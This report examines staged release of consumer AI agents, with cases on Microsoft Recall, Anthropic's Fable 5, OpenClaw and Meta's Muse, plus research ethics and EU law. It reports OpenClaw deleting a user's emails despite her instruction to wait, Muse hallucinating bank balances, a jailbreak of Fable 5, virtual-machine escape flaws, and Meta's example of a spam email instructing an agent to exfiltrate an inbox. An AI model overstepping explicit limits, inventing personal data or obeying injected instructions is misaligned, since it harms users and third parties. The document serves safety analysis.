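Lonkar, an independent researcher, proposes a procedure for deciding when an update becomes permanent. He designed it for agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools or memory, but it applies equally to updates written by engineers. Each update passes through up to four states:

1. **Candidate.** The developers freeze the update and stop adjusting it.
2. **Audit-passed.** The update has passed tests on fresh tasks that nobody used to build it, and it complies with every mandatory rule, for instance on which tools it may use.
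3. **Canary.** The update runs for real within set limits.
4. **Committed.** It has met criteria fixed before the canary began, and it replaces the current version.

To pass the audit, an update must beat the current version on at least one chosen goal by a margin set in advance. It must also stay within a set tolerance of an older reference version on every ability the company wants to protect. An update that breaks a rule fails, however high it scores. If each update were compared only with the one before and could be one point worse, ten updates could lose ten points. Comparing every update with the same reference version limits the total loss to one point.

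Lonkar also addresses the risk that a company will keep trying until an update passes by luck. All attempts share one allowance for error, and a rejection or rollback doesn't reset it. If the total allowance is 5%, the first candidate may use about 3%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%, so each new attempt needs stronger evidence.

During the canary, the company can limit the share of requests, the users, the tools, the number of tool calls, the types of data, the running time and the budget. Lonkar requires an explicit stop condition and an explicit authority to stop. For the Maria fault, the authority could be a named engineer on duty who may switch off email without calling a meeting. He also forbids the update from changing itself during the canary, because the company would then be watching something it had never audited. This rule is awkward for a consumer agent that stores new memories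 every day. A company could freeze the rules for using memory and let the contents grow, but it would have to accept that the contents also affect the agent's behaviour.

If the canary fails, the company contains the update, restores the current version and carries out compensating actions where it can. These steps can't reverse every outside effect, so Lonkar wants companies to identify irreversible actions before they switch the update on, and to apply stricter controls to them. An agent that can change records may need to run without real effects or ask for approval at this stage, while limiting the share of traffic may be enough for an agent that only summarises documents.

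Nobody has tested the procedure on a real agent. Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten updates, with an automatic judge that scored them too generously. When the judge was most generous, a gate that relied on its scores accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the series. Lonkar's gate, which first compares the judge with a more reliable procedure, accepted no harmful updates. But with 5,000 audit tasks and another 5,000 to check the judge, it also rejected about a third of the good updates. By Lonkar's formula, even 80,000 audit tasks leave an uncertainty of about one percentage point in a score, far too coarse to reveal a harm that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. Protection against rare harms has to come from the limits on the canary and the design of the actions themselves.

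### Designs that make actions easier to undo

*Parallax* (2026) proposes a security design for agents in which the system, before any destructive action, saves enough information to restore the earlier state. If the agent then deletes the wrong folder, the user can get it back. This works only for things the system controls, and the paper recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside that control.

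An agent's deletions can be undone if deleted files go to a trash folder that keeps them for, say, 30 days. This works only if the agent doesn't have permission to empty the folder.

Delaying an irreversible action gives people time to cancel it. If the agent's emails wait in an outbox for an hour, the user can notice that a tax return is addressed to the wrong Maria and stop it from being sent. The company can cancel emails too. If each of the 12,000 harmful tasks in the earlier example were an email held for an hour, a company that halted the release after 12 hours could cancel the 1,000 still waiting, provided that its emergency switch also stops the outbox. But an hour's delay would make an agent useless for buying concert tickets, and it achieves little if nobody checks the outbox and the company finds the fault a week later.

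When an agent only writes drafts, nothing goes out until the user sends it. WeChat's assistant Xiaowei worked this way in its early test. A draft protects the user more than an hour's delay in an outbox because it waits until the user acts, but a user who approves prompts by reflex will probably send drafts by reflex too.

Spending caps limit a loss but don't reverse it. A cap of $40 per purchase does not stop an agent from making the same purchase a hundred times, so the user also needs a daily cap. The card or payment service should enforce it, because an agent can lose or misread a limit that exists only in its prompt. A cap for each user still leaves the company exposed to a large total loss. If 500,000 people have a daily cap of $40, a fault that makes every agent spend up to its cap could lose $20 million in a day. Lonkar's limits on tool calls and budget would cap the total loss if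 the company applied them to the canary as a whole.

### Recall: withdrawn before it reached customers

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 as a feature of a new line of Windows computers. It regularly saves images of the screen so that users can search for anything they have seen. Recall takes no actions for the user, but its images may show passwords, messages and medical results, and anyone who copies the images can keep them permanently.

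Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) records two changes to the release, both made before the planned launch on 18 June. The company first turned Recall off by default, required users to set up Windows Hello (its system for signing in with a face, fingerprint or PIN) and added encryption. On 13 June it cancelled the broad release and said that Recall would go first to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows, "in the coming weeks".

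Microsoft made Recall generally available five months after announcing its test with Windows Insiders. *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs* (2024) announced the test on 22 November, and Microsoft extended it to computers with AMD and Intel chips two weeks later. General availability began on 25 April 2025, according to Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025), although the feature was still labelled "preview".

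Microsoft withdrew Recall in June 2024 before any customer had it, so there were no customers' images to remove. Recall keeps its images on each user's own computer. If Microsoft had withdrawn it after release, switching it off remotely would have stopped new images from being saved but would not necessarily have removed the old ones.

### Fable 5: suspended for everyone after three days

In June 2026 Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* mentioned the "release and pullback" of Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic pulled them back to comply with a government order that it disputed, though the phrase suggests that the company had found a fault and reversed the release.

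According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of security partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States.

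Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Anthropic could stop the release quickly, but it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody rather than only for the customers the order covered. Its older models stayed available. Customers who had done nothing wrong lost access, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries.

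Anthropic objected that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. It said that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that nobody had shown it a bypass that led to a harmful result. Anthropic was defending its own product, though the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

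Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic kept the model and added a classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Engineers call this "rolling forward", because it repairs the new version instead of restoring an old one. Neither the suspension nor the repair could take back what users had learned from the model in its first three days. Anthropic could look for misuse in that period more easily than many companies could, because its own rules required it to keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

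### OpenClaw: no company to press the switch

Microsoft and Anthropic could each stop a release centrally. OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers, so stopping it is up to each user.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, connected OpenClaw to her main mailbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini running it. TechBriefly (2026) reported that it deleted more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them, so the extent of the loss is uncertain.

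The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test mailbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue thought the size of the real mailbox had made the difference. When an agent's working text becomes too long, the software compresses the older parts, and Yue believed her instruction to wait was lost in this compression. Her trial could not reveal a fault that depended on size, because the test mailbox was small.

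She had also tried to make the agent more cautious by removing every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find. But telling the agent to wait did not take away its ability to delete messages. If the mail account had allowed it to read and label messages but not delete them, losing the instruction to wait would have done much less damage.

The harm-before-stop formula has no single stopping time for software like this. The developers can publish a corrected version within hours, but an agent whose owner is asleep or never installs updates keeps running the old one. The harm may also fall on people who have never heard of the software. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes an agent said to have removed another person from a waiting list. Its owner could erase the agent, but only the gym could restore that person's place.

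## What happened when Meta opened its Muse agent to US adults?

Muse runs on Meta's servers, so Meta can change or stop every copy at once, unlike the developers of OpenClaw. Muse's launch is unusually well documented because journalists obtained internal documents and posts by Meta's staff.

### The weeks before the launch

Meta's staff began using Muse in early 2026, according to Sheasha, a vice-president at the company. They let it run unattended with access to their inboxes and calendars and the ability to execute commands on a computer, "which didn't always work out as planned". Meta also ran simulated attacks on the agent and invited outside researchers to look for flaws in it through a private bug bounty programme.

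On 27 August, 12 days before the launch, Meta's engineers began urgent security work. Koebler reports that they had found several flaws in the barrier between a user's virtual machine and the rest of Meta's systems. At least one could have let an ordinary Muse user read sensitive internal Meta databases. Flaws of this type can also expose other users' machines. Several security teams worked nights and weekends on repairs and reduced the number of internal systems and network addresses the agents could reach.

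Staff had been using Muse for months by then, but ordinary use rarely exposes such flaws, because someone sorting an inbox has no reason to try to break out of a virtual machine.

### Who could use Muse on the first day?

Meta launched Muse on 8 September for people aged 18 and over in the United States. They could use it on an iPhone, an Android phone or the web, or message it in WhatsApp. *Meta Just Launched Muse, a Personal AI Agent* (Quintet, 2026) reports that the app was a free download in the American App Store but was not in the Canadian one. Meta also sold subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, but its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told Axios that the free version would be enough for "the vast majority of users".

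Meta may have first tested Muse with a small group outside the company. At 1:34 a.m. on launch day, Android Authority's *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* (2026) relayed a report from the website Testing Catalog that Muse had left internal testing. According to the report, Meta would admit outsiders slowly, by invitation code or from a waiting list. The report called the test an alpha in one place and a beta in another. By that evening, access was opening to iPhone and Android users across the country, according to Android Authority's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026).

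If the invitation stage existed, its size, length and results are not public. It may have lasted weeks, or the website may have seen only preparations for a waiting list that Meta never used. Sheasha's list of what made Muse safer includes staff use, simulated attacks and security researchers, but not a trial with ordinary consumers. Meta may also have let people in gradually after the announcement, since Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) described the app as "rolling out".

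The only limits outsiders can confirm are age and country, which left more than 250 million adults eligible. Meta made Muse free from the start and promoted it heavily to the more than 3.6 billion users of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. OpenAI and Google released their agents a few weeks later, starting with paying subscribers. By 7 October, Muse had been the most popular free iPhone app in the United States for several weeks, according to *Meta launches Muse for iPad following weeks as the top iPhone app* (Hall, 2026).

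### What protected the first users

Meta designed Muse on the assumption that an attacker might take control of the agent. Each user has a separate virtual machine, divided into two compartments. The agent works in one, where it reads web pages and emails that could contain hostile instructions, while passwords and the main safety checks are in the other. Muse can sign in to a shop with a stored password but cannot read the password, so an attacker who hijacks the agent should not be able to read it either.

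Sentinel, the second agent on the machine, can allow an action, block it or ask the user to approve it. Requests for approval don't pass through Muse's language model. Users can limit a permission to one task, service or transaction, or to a period of time. They can also let Muse read their email without letting it send any.

Executives told Axios they were aware of the danger that users would approve requests without thinking. Muse therefore requires the user's approval before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, but carries out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised without another prompt. Users can also see a record of everything Muse has done and plans to do.

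Link, the payment service, also covers lost and damaged items and offers free returns on eligible purchases. A user who receives the wrong dishwasher filter can therefore return it at no cost, but no such policy can undo the disclosure of a private email.

The public bug bounty pays its largest reward, $300,000, for a flaw that lets someone break out of Muse's virtual machine. Muse's engineers had been repairing flaws of this kind since August.

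These measures mainly restrict what a hijacked or careless agent can do to the outside world. They do much less to ensure that Muse gives its user accurate information. The virtual machine isolates Muse's computer in the cloud, but users can also give Muse permissions on their own phones and laptops. Most of the problems staff later reported came from these two gaps.

### Meta's own rule for agents

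Ten months before the launch, Meta published a rule for limiting the damage from prompt injection. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes prompt injection as a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" of all language models and names three properties that are dangerous in combination:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

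Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these in a single session. If a task needs all three, the agent must not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs "another reliable means of validation".

Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary Email-Bot. A spam message tells the bot to collect the private contents of the inbox and send them to an attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one of them stops it:

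| Property removed | How Email-Bot changes | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with everybody else's email |
| B | It runs in a test environment without the real inbox | Nearly everything the bot is for |
| C | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Speed, and replies sent while the user is asleep |

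Muse has all three properties when it buys a dishwasher filter. It reads reviews by strangers, can search the user's mailbox for the old receipt, and fills in forms on the shop's website, so it needs supervision under the rule. Meta also had a specific reason to be careful with this model. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that Muse Spark, the model family that powers the agent, is susceptible to prompt injection when it works as an agent, as are many competing models.

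For emails and purchases, Muse meets the rule by asking the user. Meta's post lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning as one way a compliant design can still fail.

It is harder to say whether Muse follows the rule between those prompts. A task such as lowering a bill involves many smaller steps that send data to other companies, and the user may have approved them in advance or not at all. Sentinel mostly supervises these steps, so Muse complies if Sentinel is a reliable means of validation. But in 2025 Meta said it was still researching the use of "oversight agents" in place of human approval, and it singled out background tasks, which Muse performs after the user closes the app, as difficult to fit into the rule. Meta may have solved these problems in the following ten months, but Sheasha describes Sentinel's design without reporting how many attacks it misses.

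Another difficulty is that Muse remembers things from one conversation to another. The rule applies to one session, so a developer could let an agent read untrusted pages in one session, clear its working text, and then let it handle private data in the next. If Muse saved a hostile instruction as a memory during the first session, the instruction could reappear in the second.

Even perfect compliance with the rule would have left much of what later went wrong unaddressed. Meta warns in its post that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) or excessive permissions. A company that follows the rule still needs other tests for these problems.

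### A stronger warning after 17 days

On 25 September, the technology publication The Information reported that Meta was adding a clearer safety warning to Muse. Reuters relayed the story on 27 September and said the warning followed an outside researcher's report of the flaw in users' virtual machines.

The reward programme worked as Meta intended, since a researcher reported the flaw to the company instead of selling it. But the flaw affected the protection that Meta had advertised most prominently, and a virtual machine that holds a person's connected accounts is a much more valuable target than a single email. A warning can persuade new users to connect fewer accounts, but it doesn't repair the flaw, and people who signed up on the first day had less information when they made that choice.

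### The security work becomes public

The public learned about the August security work on 5 October, when Koebler published an account based on internal documents and an anonymous Meta employee. In one document, a post of 18 September, three Meta executives told the infrastructure team that hosting agents for users was "a fundamentally different paradigm". A "sudden spike" in reports of flaws had prompted the work, which they said had taken a "handful of weeks and weekends". The work began only 12 days before the launch, so some of it probably continued after the public had access.

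The anonymous employee said that security teams felt they had to repair the flaws without delaying the launch, and rushed out "half-baked protections". The employee also said that many senior engineers believed Muse would inevitably lead to a massive data breach. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private, and pointed to the agent's built-in protections.

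The documents are strong evidence that the flaws existed and that Meta took them seriously. Koebler notes that such a push is not necessarily unusual before a major launch, and a company should look for flaws before customers arrive. There is much less evidence for the claim about the launch date, which comes from one unnamed person. If that claim is correct, it matters more than any single flaw, because it means engineers could fix the flaws they found but could not delay the release over them.

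Later in October, Meta paused the feature for sharing Muse content after researchers found thousands of shared links in public records.

### Unexplained bank balances and private messages

On 18 November, Reuters reporter Paul published the most detailed account of Muse's mistakes, based on more than two dozen internal posts. Muse had contacted Meta employees about childcare requests, career advice and product orders that had nothing to do with them.

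One employee had been using Muse for updates on tides and fishing weather. Earlier that month, it also listed balances for him of $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He wrote that he had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and he feared he was seeing somebody else's money.

Paul could not establish whether such messages contained other people's data or invented data. Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations and that the company had already dealt with them. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) reports that a member of Meta's AI team told colleagues the likely cause was a set of built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. The resulting hallucinations tended to concern "the most uncomfortable topics",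 such as money and security, and some users had received false updates about bitcoin.

This explanation is plausible. Language models easily make up exact-looking figures, so the cents in the balances are not evidence of a leak. Ma writes that the out-of-context messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", but does not say who confirmed this or how. Roberts said "many", not all. Outsiders therefore have to rely on Meta's statement, and only Meta can search its records for an account with those balances.

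An invented balance can still do harm if the user believes it and spends money they don't have. It also makes real leaks harder to find, because a team used to classifying strange financial messages as hallucinations may do the same with one that contains another customer's data.

If Meta's employee was right about the cause, Meta could misread its daily use figures, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, because an alarming message may bring people back to the app.

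### Testing access to Signal

Another employee reported that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague replied that he had found Muse had permission by default to see notifications on Android phones.

Paul described this post to staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute and worked with them to test it. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on several operating systems. It retrieved the text on an Android phone and an Apple laptop, but an iPhone blocked the same requests. Muse retrieved the text using permissions granted when the user first set it up, without Meta's "Connector" tool, which lets users choose the apps Muse may work with.

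The tests show that Muse could access the messages on those devices. They do not show how often it does so unasked, because the testers told it to read the messages. The employee, by contrast, had received a reminder she never requested. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026), a secondary account, adds that the tests do not establish that Muse broke Signal's encryption. Encryption protects a message in transit, but the recipient's device has to display it as readable text.

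Meta answered that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant, and that it needs to see and interact with people's computers to work for them. A spokesperson said that users on Android have to opt in to notification access, which any app can request. On a Mac, they have to allow access and then confirm it in the system settings.

Meta and its employee could both be right about what happened on her phone. She may have accepted a general request during setup without realising it covered Signal, or she may have had a staff version with different defaults. In either case, she could not have learned what Muse could read from the list of connected apps. Meta had promised at launch that people would choose which apps Muse connects to and "exactly how much access it gets". A user who never connected Signal would reasonably have assumed from this that Muse couldn't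 see it.

Apple closed part of this gap in the week of Paul's investigation, after a columnist at Inc. magazine accused Muse of reading private chats in the Messages app on his Mac. It changed its operating system to give people more control over how agents use their data. According to Bot Mutiny, the update restricted the access Muse had used on Macs and added permissions specifically for agents. The change also protects Mac users from other companies' agents, but Meta's users had to wait for Apple to make it.

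Amazon does not let Muse shop on its site, and JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let agents access customers' accounts and act on their behalf.

Meta also called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that it prioritises safety, tests extensively and continuously improves its protections. A spokesperson told Ma that employee testing is meant to produce this kind of feedback, and that the staff versions of Muse have some functions that other versions lack. "Isolated" may fit the strange messages, but it fits the Signal access less well, since the testers could reproduce it on request without a staff account.

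Meta continued to expand the release. On 7 December, 19 days after the investigation, Levytam (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Arrives on the App Store in the EU* that the app had appeared in Germany, France and Italy, after its launch in the United Kingdom.

### Why the reports give no failure rate

By November, people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times, and Meta said that about a quarter of account holders returned each day. If each download led to one account, that would be about 2.5 million daily users. The real number could be lower, because some people download an app and never sign up, or higher, because others use Muse only on the web or in WhatsApp.

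Dividing two dozen posts by 10 million downloads would not give a reliable error rate, because the posts came from employees and the downloads mostly from the public, and the two groups do not always have the same software. We also don't know how many posts Paul missed, or how many errors employees never noticed or wrote about.

Suppose that staff wrote 24 posts in ten weeks, each about a different error. If 10,000 employees used Muse daily and reported every error, they had about one error per 29,000 days of use. If only 1,000 did, the rate was about one per 2,900 days. If those 1,000 employees reported only one error in ten, it was about one per 290 days. The same posts are compatible with rates that differ by a factor of 100, and none of these assumptions is obviously wrong.

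The posts are good evidence that certain kinds of failure occur. To estimate how common they are, Meta would have to check a random sample of Muse's messages against records of what the agent had received, and publish the result.

### What a smaller first stage would have caught

Suppose Meta had first released Muse to 10,000 ordinary users for four weeks. If one user in 1,000 received a message with invented personal information each week, Muse would have sent about 40 such messages. Even if only one recipient in ten complained, Meta would have had a 98% chance of getting at least one complaint. Meta would therefore probably have caught the strange messages in a smaller stage, if the feature behind them was already active.

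Muse's access to Signal would have been even easier to find, because it did not depend on a rare coincidence and a single tester with the right phone and permissions could have discovered it. But a user would notice only if Muse mentioned a private message, and many people might just find the reminder useful. Finding the access early might not have changed the release, since Meta has treated it in public replies as something users had agreed to.

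Meta's staff used Muse for months before the public did, which was a small first stage of a kind. Yet they were still reporting strange messages in November. More early users would have helped only if Meta had been willing to delay the wider release until it had dealt with the problems they found.

A small trial could easily have missed a real leak between accounts. If the leak affected one user in a million each week, there would have been about a 4% chance that anyone in a four-week trial of 10,000 people encountered it. Among 10 million users, it would occur about ten times a week. The leak would have been even less likely to appear in the trial if it occurred only when Meta's servers were busy.

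Finding the flaws in the virtual machines takes skill and effort, not a large number of ordinary users. Meta opened its bug bounty to everyone on the day it opened the product to the public, so most outside researchers began looking just as people began connecting their mailboxes. If Meta had opened the bounty but limited the product to a small group of customers for the first month, researchers could have searched while few people's data was at risk.

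A cap of 10,000 users would have done less to contain the most serious flaw from August. It would have limited the number of mailboxes inside Muse but not the amount of data in Meta's internal databases, which one malicious user among the 10,000 could have reached.

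## Which safeguards do these launches usually lack?

No regulator had to approve Muse before Meta offered it to every adult in the United States, and Meta had not said publicly what result would make it stop. Medical researchers who test treatments on people work under stricter rules, with safeguards that are rare in the release of consumer agents: informed consent, stop criteria published in advance, independent review before a trial grows, protection for people outside the trial, incident reports and compensation for harm.

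### Sixteen conditions for a responsible experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. He starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described. While a technology is new, its makers can easily change it but don't know what it will do to society. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is hard. Van de Poel proposes introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and adjusting, which is also the idea behind a staged rollout.

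To decide when such an experiment is acceptable, he went through three codes for research on human beings: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule, which governs much research in the United States. He sorted their demands under four principles of medical ethics and adapted them to technology. The result was sixteen conditions:

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits; monitoring that respects privacy; ability and willingness to change or stop; containment of risks; growth in deliberate steps; flexibility, with no lock-in; no damage to resilience |
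| Doing good | A reasonable expectation of social benefit; clear responsibility for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment |
| Respecting autonomy | Informed subjects; approval by democratically legitimised bodies; influence for subjects over the experiment; freedom to withdraw |
| Justice | Protection for vulnerable people; a fair distribution of hazards and benefits; reversal of harm or, where that is impossible, compensation |

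Consumer agent launches do fairly well on parts of the first row, because companies monitor their agents, can change them overnight and often release them to more people in steps. The launches do worse on the last two rows, which concern what a company owes to the people it exposes to its agents.

### How far the comparison with drug trials goes

A new drug reaches patients in phases, and each has a rough counterpart in the release of an agent:

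| Phase | Typical number of people | Main question | Nearest step for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Which dose is safe? | Use by staff, with limited powers |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? | A small pilot |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Is it better than a placebo or the usual treatment? | An A/B test, or a release to paying subscribers |
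| Approval | | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | The company's own decision to expand |
| 4 | Everyone who takes the drug | Are there rare or slow harms? | Telemetry and complaints |

The biggest difference (fourth row) is that the maker of an agent usually judges its own results, whereas a drug company has to give its trial results to a regulator, which decides whether the drug may go on sale.

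Drug trials also miss rare harms. By the rule of three, if none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a given side effect, the trial rules out only rates above about one in 1,000, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. An agent's maker can enroll 3,000 users in minutes, so it could run a much larger trial than any drug company.

A drug-style trial of an agent would be harder to interpret than a trial of a drug. The agent may get a new model between stages of its release, whereas a drug is the same molecule in phase 3 and in the pharmacy. Attackers also adapt their methods to exploit popular software, but nobody redesigns a disease to exploit a popular drug. An agent writes to people other than its user, while a drug mostly affects the person who takes it. Agents are safer to test in one respect, because the maker can switch off every copy within hours but can't remove a drug from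 patients who have already swallowed it.

### What developers publish about agent safety

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest count of what companies disclose. It records what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by 31 December 2025. It predates Muse, Dots and Xiaowei but includes earlier agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The index's website still showed this edition in June 2026.

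| What the developer had made public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way for the user to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A bug bounty or another channel for reporting flaws | 18 |
| A general framework for AI safety | 15 |
| Scores on tests of capability | 9 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Safety tests by outsiders | 3 |

The Index has eight fields for each agent on safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of the 240 fields (56%) were empty. The share was highest for business agents, at 66%. For chat and browser agents, which are closer to the products consumers use, it was 49% (66 of 136).

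The Index measures what an outsider can check, so a company with an empty field may have run many tests that it never published. Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" when they could find no public information and "none" when they could confirm the absence. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments.

### Does the EU's AI Act cover a shopping agent?

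The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It has no separate category for agents, but its rules for AI systems and models apply to them too, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. Most of the relevant duties apply only to "high-risk" systems.

A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product that requires an outside safety assessment, if it helps keep such a product safe, or if its maker intends it for certain sensitive uses. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a summary from Latvia's central bank, lists employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services among these uses, but not purchases such as a dishwasher filter.

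Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose agent still counts as high-risk if its maker presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude the sensitive uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. For example, a parent might ask an agent to rank applicants for a nanny job, which looks like recruitment, one of the listed uses. If the maker had not clearly ruled out such tasks, the whole agent could be high-risk. The Commission published this draft for comment in May 2026, and such guidelines do not bind the courts.

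Even if an agent qualifies as high-risk, its maker has time to comply. Amendments in July 2026 postponed the duties for sensitive uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A system with a sensitive use that is already on the market by the 2027 date is exempt unless its maker substantially modifies it after that. Consumer agents change so often that many would probably lose this exemption, but someone has to decide which updates count as substantial. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

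Some rules already apply to every agent in the EU, including bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people. The July amendments also made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the sole supervisor of most AI systems built by the same company as their underlying model. These would include agents from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### Informed consent

People give informed consent if they know what they are joining, are free to refuse and can leave without a penalty. For tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions, the AI Act requires the company to explain the test's purpose, how long it will last and what inconvenience it may cause (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*). Participants must also learn how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded, and get a copy of their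 dated consent.

This rule covers tests before a high-risk system goes on the market, so it would not apply to the launch of an ordinary consumer agent, even one labelled a research preview.

Among the recent launches, Anthropic's browser pilot came closest to this standard. Its first outside users had volunteered, and Anthropic had published the share of attacks that succeeded. Muse's first users joined before the company strengthened its warning. Some of Xiaowei's testers may not have known they were in a test. Companies do not disclose whether they tell individual users that they are in an A/B test of an agent.

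Van de Poel doubts that individual consent can work for new technology. A company may be unable to identify everyone its product affects, and even if it could, asking each person would give everyone a veto. The information a sensible person would want may also not exist yet. When Muse launched, for instance, nobody could have known how often it would invent a bank balance for a member of the public. He therefore replaces individual consent with a combination of information, collective approval, influence and the right to withdraw.

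#### Facebook's experiment on emotions

The best-known dispute about consent to a live product test concerns a study of Facebook users that the scientific journal PNAS published in June 2014. Adam Kramer of Facebook carried out the study with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who were both then at Cornell University. In July, the journal's editor published a warning about it, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014).

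In January 2012, Facebook tested whether emotions spread through a social network without face-to-face contact. For a week, it changed the News Feed, the page that shows friends' posts, for 689,003 people. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time a person loaded the page, each post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out. Each group had a control group, for which Facebook left out a similar share of posts at random.

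The researchers then counted the emotional words in what people wrote themselves:

| Change to the News Feed | Positive words in people's own posts | Negative words in people's own posts |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts | Down 0.1 percentage points | Up 0.04 points |
| Fewer negative posts | Up 0.06 points | Down 0.07 points |

The largest of these effects is one fewer positive word per 1,000, or about 0.02 standard deviations. With so many participants, the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study measured words, and a person can write a slightly gloomier post without feeling worse. The small average also does not rule out harm, because a few people who were already depressed might have reacted strongly without noticeably changing it.

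The public outcry over Facebook's emotional contagion experiment was more about consent and oversight than the size of the effect. *Emotional Contagion*, from the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, lists two main complaints, that participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that no outsider had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. The researchers had argued that accepting Facebook's data policy amounted to informed consent. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project was outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

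Verma wrote that informed consent and a chance to opt out are best practice in most studies, and that Facebook may not have fully followed these principles when it collected its data. But he did not accuse Facebook of breaking the law or withdraw the paper. As a private company, Facebook had no duty to follow the Common Rule.

#### Why US research rules seldom bind product tests

The Common Rule applies mainly to research that the federal government conducts or funds, and it defines research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to general knowledge. A company that pays for its own A/B test to choose between two versions of an agent usually falls outside the rule on both grounds. Drug and medical device makers are the main exception, because separate federal rules cover their trials.

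*The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014) recounts two decades of debate about ending this exemption. President Clinton and a federal committee on radiation experiments were among those who wanted to end it on moral grounds, but the prevailing view was that extending the rule to all research on people would be cumbersome and impractical to enforce. That argument is strong for a test of two button colours but weaker for a test of two versions of an agent, one of which asks the user less often before sending an email.

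### Stop criteria published in advance

A useful stop criterion specifies a harm, a rate, a way of measuring that rate and a person who must act. A company might announce that it will expand a release only if its checks show that the agent sends private documents to the wrong person in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. Readers could then use the rule of three to work out that the company would have to check about 300,000 independent tasks and find no cases.

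Publishing a numerical safety limit makes it harder for a company to change that limit under pressure. In August 2026, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.6 despite worse results in simulated conversations about self-harm. Outsiders could not tell whether the release had crossed one of OpenAI's own limits, because the company had not published one.

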